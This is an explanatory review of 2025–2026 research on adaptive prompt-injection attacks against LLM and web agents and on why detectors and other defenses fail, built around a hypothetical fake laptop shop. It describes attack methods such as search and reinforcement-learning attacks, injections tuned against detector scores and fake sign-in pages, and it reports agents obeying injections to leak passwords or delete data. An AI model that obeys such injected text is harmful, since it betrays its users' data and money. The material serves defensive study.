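- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write the attacks. The model makes five attempts in a row, with the target's response to each, and training then adjusts its parameters in favour of whatever scored well.
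- A search attack leaves the attacking model as it is and works more like breeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and wrote eight new variants per round, up to a limit of 800 queries to the target.
- Human attackers write and revise the texts themselves.

The reinforcement-learning attack sometimes improved suddenly. Against the Data Sentinel defense, the attacking model failed at first. Midway through training it found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked. A developer who had stopped the test early would have concluded that the defense was sound.

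### Twelve defenses under attack

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defenses of four types and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to succeed. For eight of the defenses they used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work with email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. In one scenario, the user asks who is attending a meeting, and an attacker who controls the calendar event's description wants the agent to email a stranger. The researchers ran 80 such scenarios. The search attack's success rate is the share of scenarios in which it found at least one injection that worked.

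Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell outside content from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against these two in as little as 1% of scenarios, while the search attack succeeded in over 95%. The third, RPO, adds a passage that an algorithm tuned to block jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

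Three more defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model trained against prompt injection. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. StruQ, which also targets prompt injection, was originally tested on whether an attacker could make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task. In a repeat of that test, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time. The same attack had a 100% success rate on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks.

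Four of the defenses are detectors, the type closest to a separate fake-shop detector. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to recognise malicious text, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded in 71% of the AgentDojo scenarios against PIGuard and in 90% or more against each of the other detectors. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes. Nasr and colleagues say the detectors couldn't flag such notes without also flagging many more harmless ones.

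The last two defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model the outside content along with a secret key to repeat, and treats the content as hostile if the model fails to repeat the key. On the OpenPromptInject benchmark, the attacker got past this check and made the main model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defense.

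MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action must have come from the outside content. The search attack beat MELON in 76% of AgentDojo scenarios on a Llama model without any information about how MELON works, because some injections happened to take effect only in the first run. Given a full description of MELON, the attacking model wrote injections designed to take effect only in that run, and the rate rose to 95%.

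The AgentDojo results for two of the agent models give a fuller picture:

| Defense added | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (GPT-5 Mini) | Search attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
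| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A defense should get credit only for the difference between its row and the first row. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that difference is at most 11 percentage points for every defense except PIGuard. PIGuard's difference is 29 points, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gandalf the Red* that evaluations of such defenses often ignore both this loss of usefulness to legitimate users and attackers' ability to adapt.

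GPT-5 Mini was much harder to attack, and with Spotlighting it resisted in more than half of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe that more attempts per scenario would have broken it too, but they didn't test this. Their main result, an attack success rate of over 90% for most defenses, therefore depends partly on which model the defense was protecting.

### The human contest

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants submitted one injection at a time, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were facing or whether it had a defense. Together they beat every challenge, with 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

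The researchers could compare people with the search attack on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. The search attack succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on each. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack, so the result doesn't show that a typical person is better than the software. Up to several hundred people also started afresh on each scenario, while the search attack got only one run, though a scammer could run it many times.

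The contest results look very different when measured per attempt. In one scenario, 11.1% of injections worked against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, and only 0.4% worked with MELON. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, MELON failed there because at least one attack succeeded, but it also made success about 28 times rarer. That could matter a great deal to a scammer for whom each attempt costs money or risks exposure. Other defenses had no such effect. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of injections worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 9.3% without it. These comparisons are rough because not everyone attempted every challenge.

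### Limits of the tests

The automated attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, so it could use a drop from 95% to 70% likely hostile as a sign of progress. The shop's operator may not have this advantage, since a commercial agent might show only that it had stopped. Participants in the human contest worked from the agent's visible reasoning and actions and still beat the detectors, which partly answers this objection, though many commercial agents reveal less than that.

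The success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers kept each developer's own benchmark and measure of success. The attacks reached 98% against RPO on harmful requests and 71% against PIGuard on calendar entries, but this doesn't show that RPO is weaker. The rates also don't show how much effort a scammer would need, which the researchers didn't set out to measure.

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside content, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their score of 12 out of 12 therefore can't be generalized to all prompt-injection defenses. The omission doesn't weaken the case against learned detection, since the omitted defenses don't rely on recognising deception. Nasr and colleagues add that planning first works only for a limited set of tasks. For example,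 an agent that has to look at several shops before choosing a laptop can't settle everything in advance.

### Two more studies from 2025

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already defeated eight defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025). Three were detectors, one trained the model, and the other four changed the input, for example by rephrasing the outside content. The researchers used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which injected instructions tell the agent to harm the user directly or steal data. With white-box access, they computed a string of characters to attach to each malicious instruction.

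To beat a detector, the researchers optimised the string so that the agent would obey the instruction and the detector would label the text harmless. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea against detectors of adversarial images in 2017. A detector from Protect AI flagged 61% of the original attacks on one agent, but only 1% of the optimised ones. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defenses.

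These agents ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, two small open models that were far from the best even in 2025. Without any defense, only 9% of the original attacks succeeded against the Llama agent, so part of the rise in success rate to over 50% may come from a stronger attack on the model rather than a weakness in the defenses. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defenses affected harmless requests.

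The third study, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how Google DeepMind tests its own Gemini models by attacking them. Seven of the researchers also worked on the paper by Nasr and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent. In the main test, the user asks the agent to summarize a meeting invitation. The invitation contains an injection meant to make the agent copy the user's passport number into a calendar event the attacker can read.

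Shi and colleagues set attackers a harder task than AgentDojo, where the attacker could write a new injection for each scenario. They required a single injection to work across many conversations that the attacker had never seen, and counted the share of conversations in which it did. A scam page likewise has to fool whichever agents visit it.

They first tuned injections on an undefended Gemini 2.0 and tried them on eight defended versions. Then they repeated the tuning on each defended version. The table gives the result of the best of three automated attacks in each case.

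| Defense | How it works | Tuned on the undefended model | Tuned on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Adds a description and examples of injections before the outside content | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside content as untrusted | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the outside content | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
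| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Asks another model whether the response obeys the outside content | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the outside content, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Asks another model whether the response fits the user's request, without showing it the outside content | 0.4% | 3.0% |

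The last two defenses largely held up, which makes them the best counterexamples in the three studies. Shi and colleagues suspect that both, like the other classifiers, are overfitted to a simple test in which the attacker wants the agent to take one extra action, and that they might do worse against more complex attacks. The Warning would also hinder a user who wanted the agent to share private data with a trusted person.

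The user instruction classifier would likely miss the fake laptop shop for a different reason. It flags actions that don't fit the user's request, such as copying a passport number when the user asked for a meeting summary. But the user asked for a laptop at up to $1,200, and buying one for $900 fits that request. The classifier doesn't take the page as input, so it would have little basis for flagging the purchase.

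### Why static tests mislead

Nasr and colleagues found that evaluations can overstate how well a defense handles new attacks, because public collections of attacks are small and developers often build a defense around examples much like those in the test. As an extreme example, a detector trained and tested on the same 500 injections could score perfectly by memorising them and still miss the 501st. In most uses of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still useful because most new cases resemble the old ones, but it is less useful against an attacker who deliberately produces cases that don't.

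Fixed attacks also go out of date. People collect them because they worked on some earlier model, and newer models may resist them without an added defense. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense in place, so every defense added to that model got a perfect score whether or not it contributed anything. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios, both against the undefended model and with PromptGuard added.

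Google nearly drew the wrong conclusion from such a test. It had trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections, each paired with a safe response. It then tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing injections it had tuned on Gemini 2.0. These injections had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, even though they involved tools that the training hadn't covered.

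When Shi and colleagues tuned new injections on Gemini 2.5 itself, their best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. They write that without this second test they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it was. The training had more effect in an email scenario that more closely resembled the training data, where the same attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. It also cut the success rate of an attack that relied on strings of random words from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. Adding the Warning to the trained model reduced the best attack's success rate there to 6.2%.

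Adaptive tests can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In the results for Gemini 2.0, injections tuned against the retrieved data classifier succeeded 14.8% of the time, but injections tuned on the undefended model succeeded against the same classifier 68.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses disrupt the feedback that guides the search without removing the errors, much as obfuscated gradients did in image classifiers. A real attacker would use the more successful injections, so 68.2% is the better estimate of the attack success rate, though it is still a lower bound.

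### Newer defenses

Some developers had already tested their defenses adaptively. Meta's model card for the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign reports that attacks it labels "adaptive" succeeded 0.5% and 11.5% of the time on two instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 89.4% and 97.1% for the undefended model. The 96% found by Nasr and colleagues was for the 70-billion-parameter version on AgentDojo, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But the large gap suggests that a developer's "adaptive" attack can be far weaker than an outsider's.

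Developers of more recent defenses tend to make more careful claims. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method and claims robustness only against static injections. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defense the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They left these runs out of their results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

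Other researchers have made the adaptive attacker part of the design. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test with a separate attacker trained against each defended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defense except secret credentials. It also requires the agent to finish the user's task despite the attack, so an agent that spots the injection and gives up doesn't pass. By that standard, an agent that recognised the fake laptop shop would still have to buy the laptop from a real one.

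The strongest recent models do better than those of 2025. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with another copy of Argon as the attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries. At the largest budget it resisted 66%, so about a third of the attacks succeeded. This is still a clear advance on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the search attack broke in every AgentDojo scenario, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

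All these figures depend on how good the attacker is. The same study compared two attacks on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An existing attack tool broke 2 of them, and changing its number of turns didn't seem to help. The researchers' own attack broke 6 with only 25 queries to the target. They also found it hard to compare their work with earlier adaptive attacks, because few of those come with code others can run.

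*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that kept revising its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Across more than 20,000 attacks, every defense that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. The exception, a filter written in ordinary application code rather than learned, checked each response before delivering it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

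Such a filter is easier to build than a fake-shop detector, because the developer knows in advance which secrets must not get out. A payment to a fraudster has no comparable marker, since it goes through the same form fields as a payment to an honest shop. Code could compare the shop's web address with a list of approved merchants, but that would be a structural control.

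## Adaptive attacks on web agents and their page detectors

Most of the agents in the tests described so far read email and calendar entries, but an agent that shops for a laptop reads web pages full of menus, adverts and pop-ups. In 2026, three groups of researchers ran adaptive attacks on web agents, and one group's targets included fairly recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attacks usually succeeded, although one model resisted most of them.

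### Injections from real websites

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain a prompt injection. The researchers work at Purdue, Rutgers and Perplexity, the company that makes Comet. For 32,187 of the pairs, they used injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection's wording but rewrote the page around it to protect privacy. The other injections came from an earlier benchmark.

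The researchers labelled about 96% of these injections as explicit, rather than indirect or stealthy. Subtler ones may be missing because the researchers selected pages from real websites with automated checks that could have overlooked them. A page qualified only if the agent's classifier flagged it or it matched a list of suspicious patterns. Three language models then voted twice each on whether it contained an injection, and at least four of the six votes had to be yes.

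For the adaptive attack, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,024 tasks and ran them on seven agents in a sandbox with invented files, messages and private data. They decided in advance what would count as a successful attack on each task. The attack began with the original injection. If it failed, one language model analyzed what the agent had done, and another rewrote the injection. The rewriting model could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The attack stopped when it succeeded or after 64 attempts.

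The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded at least once. The last two columns break down the adapted results by the attacker's goal.

| Agent's model | Original injection | Adapted, up to 64 attempts | State-changing goals | Answer-only goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
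| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

Results on the original injections would have been a poor guide to which agent to trust. Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5 on those injections, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on three times as many tasks against Kimi K2 as against Sonnet 5.

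The first two columns compare a single attempt with up to 64, so repetition alone could explain some of the increase, though probably not most of it for GPT-5.5. With 64 independent attempts at a 0.49% chance each, an attacker would succeed on about 27% of tasks, compared with the 65% observed. The same calculation for Sonnet 5 gives 73%, compared with the 31% observed. Sonnet 5 was evidently easy to attack on a few tasks and resisted firmly on the rest, so we can't tell from its figures how much the rewriting helped.

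With an answer-only goal, the attacker wants to change what the agent tells the user. With a state-changing goal, the attacker wants the agent to change data in an application, such as by submitting a form. Paying the fake laptop shop is a state change, so the state-changing column is the most relevant one. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker reached a state-changing goal on 23 of 291 tasks. That rate is low for an attacker with 64 attempts per task, but still high if each success costs someone $900. Answer-only attacks can also be expensive, because an agent that reports that the fake shop belongs to the real retailer may persuade users to make the payment themselves.

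The attacker beat all seven agents on 284 tasks, even though he attacked each agent separately. That is about nine in ten of the 314 tasks on which he beat Sonnet 5. Some combinations of page, task and goal seem hard for any current agent to handle safely. However, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 weren't among the seven, and Chen and colleagues tested them only with the original injections.

### Adding a detector

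Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a detector in front of it. They had trained this detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on their own page pairs. It checked every page before the agent read it, and the software replaced any flagged page with a notice that the page was blocked. The agent then carried on with its task.

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages that contained the original injections. The adaptive attacker still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks after 64 attempts, compared with 93.55% without the detector. For state-changing goals, the detector reduced the attacker's success rate from 82.13% to 66.67%.

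The detector was more useful against an attacker with few attempts. After eight attempts, the attacker's success rate was 60.35% with the detector and 78.91% without it. Counting each failure as 64 attempts, the attacker needed an average of about 17 attempts per task with the detector and 10 without it. With the detector, the success rate was still rising late in the search, from 69.63% after 16 attempts to 84.18% after 64, so more attempts would probably have raised it further. The detector also blocked some harmless pages, and the agent finished fewer of the user's ordinary tasks.

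In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the detector had classified the page as harmless. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page. In some of these, the attacker only wanted to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can also do.

In 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks on the protected agent, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user would often have had no reason to suspect anything. The laptop shopper, for example, might get the laptop he asked for while the agent had also sent his address to a stranger.

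Chen and colleagues tested the detector only with Flash-Lite, one of the easiest agents to attack, so a page that got past the detector usually succeeded against the agent too. With Sonnet 5 behind the same detector, the attacker would need a page that gets past the detector and that Sonnet 5 also obeys. Such pages should be rarer, and this pairing might do noticeably better than either defense alone.

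### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues tested whether models that can recognise an injection also ignore it, using fifteen models and the original injections. In one test, they gave the model a page with a definition and examples of prompt injection, and asked whether the page contained one. In a separate test, they gave the same model the same page as part of a user's task, along with tools for actions such as sending email. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the agent had followed the injection.

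The fifteen models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had labelled the same page as an attack when asked about it directly.

The 74% figure covers only cases in which the model followed the injection, which were rare for some models. It isn't the share of recognised injections that models follow. GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.59% of pages and GPT-5.5 on 1.97%, compared with 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 19.74% for Sonnet 5. Small models could instead miss the injection and follow it, as Llama 3.1 8B did on 18.95% of pages.

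The models' published accuracy and false-positive rates imply that they flagged an average of roughly 78% of the pages with injections. They had flagged the pages whose injections they later followed almost as often. This comparison is rough because it pools very different models, but it suggests that being able to recognise an injection did little to stop a model from following it.

The instructions may explain part of this gap. The model was told to look for attacks in the detection test, but during the task it was told to carry out every step the request needed without pausing for confirmation. An agent instructed by its developer to stop and ask when a page looked suspicious might have done better.

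Chen and colleagues also defined following broadly, counting an agent as having followed an injection if it merely moved towards what the injection asked, for example by adopting a requested tone or attempting an action that didn't go through. This helps explain how Sonnet 5 followed about a fifth of the injections even though the original injections achieved the attacker's goal on only 2.05% of its tasks in the adaptive test. Sonnet 5 also followed far more of the original injections than GPT-5.5 did, yet it resisted adaptive attacks much better, so small lapses on fixed injections are evidently a bad predictor of serious failures under attack.

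The result means that training a model to recognise deception may not be enough. If the same gap exists for fake shops, an agent could correctly identify the laptop shop as fake when asked, yet still buy from it during a shopping task. A developer could close this gap by requiring a separate verdict before each payment and blocking the payment if the model judges the shop to be fake. The model would then be acting as a detector, which an adaptive attacker can try to fool, as happened with Flash-Lite.

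### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark built from pop-ups like the "session expired" notice on the fake laptop shop. The pop-ups prompt the visitor to sign in, pass a security check, or allow something such as notifications. Their buttons lead to a page the attacker controls or start a download. A button's destination is in the page's code but doesn't appear on the screen, so a detector that uses only screenshots lacks the most important evidence.

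Researchers from the University of Utah tested two types of agent. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot and chooses where to click. A browser-use agent also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields with their labels. They combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes into 180 pages for each type of agent. The outcomes were downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in form, and granting a permission on the attacker's page. The researchers counted an agent as compromised if it did the harmful thing before the defense intervened. Typing any text into the sign-in form was enough, so a compromise didn't necessarily involve a real password.

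The adaptive attacker knew how each defense worked but not its parameters. After each failure, a language model used the defense's feedback to rewrite the pop-up's text and adjust the background, for up to ten rounds per page. The researchers then ran the selected page three more times and measured how often it compromised the agent. The average across all defenses was 91.99% of runs for browser-use agents and 91.87% for computer-use agents.

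These averages overstate how much the adaptive search mattered. The fixed pages compromised the defended agents in about 81% of browser-use runs and 78% of computer-use runs before any rewriting. The table shows the undefended agents and five of the defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adapted | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
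| None | | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| WARD-2B | A trained model looks for malicious content in the page | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| WASP prompt | The agent's prompt warns it about conflicting instructions | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| In-Context Defense | The agent's prompt includes examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | A separate model checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
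| SnapGuard | A detector checks the screenshot's visual complexity and looks for phrases that prompt an action | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |

Most of the defenses had failed before the attacker adapted the pages. Three of the detectors flagged none of the fixed pages, and WARD-2B missed nearly all of them. Adaptation mattered mainly against defenses that had been working. With SnapGuard in place, the fixed pages compromised the browser-use agent in 15.9% of runs, and the adapted pages did so in 80.6%.

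SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental, because nearly all of its alarms came from a complexity check that flagged the test pages for looking too plain. That plainness came from how the researchers had built the pages rather than from the deception. The attacker could see both the measured value and the threshold, and in one published example, a busier background got past the check.

The results of DeAction and In-Context Defense had a sounder basis. DeAction often blocked the granting of permissions unrelated to the user's task, and In-Context Defense included examples of refusing to enter a password. Both remained partly effective against the attacks they were designed for. Even after adaptation, only 43.3% of DeAction's browser-use runs with a permission page ended in compromise. But DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on harmless pages, so some of its protection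 came from flagging runs indiscriminately.

Part of the increase from fixed to adapted pages must have come from the rewriting making the pop-ups more convincing to the agent, rather than from evading detectors. For the three detectors that had never raised an alarm, the browser-use compromise rate still rose from 89.3% to around 95%, even though there were no alarms to avoid. The researchers ran no adaptive search against the undefended agents, so one can't subtract this effect precisely.

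Wording pop-ups like ordinary site notices weakened some defenses more than the adaptive search did. Zhang and colleagues also tested pop-ups from an older benchmark that openly state the malicious task, and WARD-2B, DeAction and SnapGuard stopped all of these attacks on the browser-use agent. When the pop-ups looked like ordinary site notices, the compromise rate with WARD-2B rose from zero to 87%, before the attacker had received any feedback. Retraining WARD-2B on these pop-ups enabled it to stop all of them, but it also flagged many harmless pop-ups. The injections in BrowseSafe++ are mostly explicit, so high detection rates on that benchmark may also drop when injections are disguised.

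The agents in these tests ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without a defense, it fell for the fixed pages about nine times in ten. A more capable agent might have dismissed many of the pop-ups. But the attacker was also limited, since the same small model rewrote the pages and had only ten rounds. The 92% is therefore neither an upper limit on what attackers can do nor a good estimate of the risk to someone using Sonnet 5.

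### Whether the pages work on other agents

A scammer who can't experiment on the agent his victims use could tune his page on another agent and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a model he didn't tune it on. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pages that had compromised the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs. Without further changes, they showed these pages to two other agents with the same defenses, one running on Gemma-4-12B-it and the other on Muse-Glimmer-30B.

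The pages compromised Gemma in 84.1% of browser-use runs and 92.2% of computer-use runs. For Muse, the rates were 94.7% and 83.9%. The same pages compromised the original Qwen agent in 96.6% of browser-use runs and 98.3% of computer-use runs, so switching targets reduced the attacker's success rate fairly little.

These rates cover only pages that had already succeeded, though a scammer would probably select pages the same way. It is less clear how much of the success came from the search, since the fixed pop-ups had fooled Qwen without any tuning and the other two agents may be just as easy to fool. Most of the defenses also barely helped on these pages. Gemma's browser-use agent, for instance, was compromised about as often with most of them as with none. The test therefore shows that a scam page can work on several small agents from different developers, but not that tricks tuned against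 one strong agent would work on another.

### Finding a place for the injection

In the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers chose the page where the attack started. *MUZZLE* (2026), by Syros, Rose and colleagues at Northeastern University and Mozilla, also automates this choice. The attacker can post content on ordinary websites, such as a comment or a reply to a listing, and can host their own pages. They have to work out where the agent will look.

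The MUZZLE software first runs the agent on a harmless task and records its exchanges with the language model. It uses this record to rank the places on the site where an outsider could leave text that the agent would read. It then puts a placeholder in the best of these places, runs the agent again to see the surrounding context, and writes and revises an injection to fit. Finally, it runs the complete attack. If the agent saw the injection and ignored it, the software rewrites the text. If the agent never saw it, the software tries another place.

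Syros and colleagues tested this in a sandbox with a code repository, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool. They report 44 attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's entire objective, such as deleting an account or posting a scam link. Their tables show that these were the successful searches out of 100, with many repeats of the same objective. The agents had no dedicated defense against prompt injection and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, which are weaker than today's leading models.

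In the main test, which used GPT-4o, the agent started to pursue the attacker's objective in 43 of 55 runs but completed it in only 18. It often returned to the user's task partway through, especially before an irreversible action such as deleting something. The software found 9 of the 18 complete attacks before learning from any failed full run, and the other 9 afterwards. Learning from failure mattered most for attacks that crossed from one website to another. In one of these, a reply on the classified-ads site led the agent to delete a table of orders from a separate database, but only after several revisions.

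Once MUZZLE had found a working attack, the attack usually worked again. Syros and colleagues reran attacks on three of the sites ten times each, and 86.7% of the runs succeeded, compared with 20% for a fixed template from earlier research. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose objectives for which it had already found an attack. The success rate on reruns still matters to a scammer, who needs a page that works on many visits.

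One of the attacks combined an injection with a deceptive page. GPT-4o tended to hesitate when an injection told it directly to leak the user's password. The software instead used an injection to send the agent to a fake sign-in page and presented signing in as a verification step that the task required. This false explanation got the agent to submit the username and password in four of five runs.

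Syros and colleagues later ran nine detectors on pages containing injections that MUZZLE had generated. Data Sentinel caught 32% of them while flagging 5.5% of harmless pages, and the first version of PromptGuard caught about 22% while flagging 1.8%. A detector from Protect AI caught about 90% but also flagged 98% of the harmless pages, which made it useless in practice. MUZZLE hadn't tuned its injections against any of these detectors, so the results show how badly a detector can do on unfamiliar attacks. A search aimed at the detectors could only have found more errors.

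### How far the results carry

The headline percentages aren't comparable. GPT-5.5's 65% is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 64 attempts worked, and the successful injection might fail if the attacker tried it again. AdaptiveVPI's 92% is how often a page the attacker had already selected worked in new runs, which is closer to what a scammer could expect per visit. MUZZLE produced a complete attack in 44 of 100 searches.

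The results from Chen and colleagues matter most for users of current agents, because they tested much stronger models and the attacker had the largest budget. The results support premise 2 for all seven agents, but to very different degrees. Finding a working attack was routine against Kimi K2 and uncommon against Sonnet 5 when the attacker wanted a state change. Whether users can rely on learned skepticism therefore depends on the model and on what the attacker wants it to do.

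The evidence on detectors is weaker. Researchers ran adaptive attacks on BrowseSafe-Guard and the AdaptiveVPI defenses, but only with agents that were easy to fool. The detectors couldn't protect those agents, but the results don't show how well a good detector would work with a resistant agent.

Shopping is also a small part of these tests, with only 183 of the 38,675 page pairs in BrowseSafe++ involving a checkout page. Most of the attacks try to make the agent do something the user never asked for. That can reveal the attack, as it sometimes did with DeAction, but the fake laptop shop doesn't need the agent to do anything outside the user's request.

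## False claims without injected instructions

Attacks that turn an agent against its user's request often succeed, but this doesn't mean that pages that only make false claims, like the fake laptop shop, will too. False claims could be harder to detect than injections because the page may contain no sign that they're false, or easier because they conflict with facts outside the page.

### When the honest and the fake page are identical

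A prompt injection puts something on the page that an honest page doesn't need, so a good enough reader could notice it. The pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI, for example, hid their destinations from the screen but still had them in the code. But the operator of a fake shop can copy the real retailer's laptop page in full, including its code, so that only the web address and the recipient of the card number differ.

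Suppose 1,000 agents open this laptop page in a month, 990 of them on the retailer's site and 10 on the copy. A detector that reads only the page gets the same input all 1,000 times. Let *q* be the probability that it flags this input. On average it misses 10 × (1 − *q*) fakes and wrongly flags 990 × *q* honest pages, so the expected number of errors is

10 × (1 − *q*) + 990 × *q* = 10 + 980 × *q*

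The most accurate detector never flags the page (*q* = 0). It makes 10 errors and is right 99% of the time, but it catches no fakes. A detector that catches 90% of visits to the copy also blocks 90% of visits to the real retailer.

A fixed rule does as well as any detector here, even if we count costs instead of errors. Suppose a missed fake costs $900 and a false alarm costs $5 of the user's time. Passing every page then costs $9,000 a month, and flagging every page costs $4,950. Flagging is cheaper, but the agent can then never buy this laptop without help. If a false alarm cost more than about $9.09, passing every page would be cheaper.

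Fake shops usually resemble honest ones only in part. Let *h*(*x*) be the number of visits to honest shops with page *x*, and *s*(*x*) the number of visits to fake shops with the same page. For each page, the best detector gives whichever verdict is right more often, so the smallest possible number of errors is

Σ over all *x* of min( *h*(*x*), *s*(*x*) )

Statisticians call the corresponding error rate the Bayes error. The table gives made-up numbers for 1,000 visits, before and after the scammers improve their pages.

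| Kind of page | Honest shops | Fake shops, before | Fake shops, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 700 | 20 | 100 |
| Plain | 190 | 30 | 0 |
| Full of mistakes | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Before the change, the best detector flags only the pages full of mistakes. It makes 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 errors and catches half of the fakes. Afterwards the minimum is 100 errors, the same as with no detector. A better model or more training data can't lower that number, because the pages no longer contain enough information to tell the shops apart.

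For exact copies, then, premise 1 doesn't depend on any weakness of learned models. Premise 2 becomes trivial, since the operator can copy a page instead of searching for an error. But the same limit applies to hand-written rules and human shoppers who look only at the page. The argument therefore counts against any method that judges a shop by its page alone.

A scammer who copies a retailer exactly has to copy its prices too, so he can't attract agents with a bargain. An invented shop can offer any price and still look like thousands of honest small shops.

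### Facts outside the page

The reply to this argument is that the two shops differ in ways the page doesn't show. If the detector also receives the web address and has a record of the retailer's real address, it can classify all 1,000 visits correctly.

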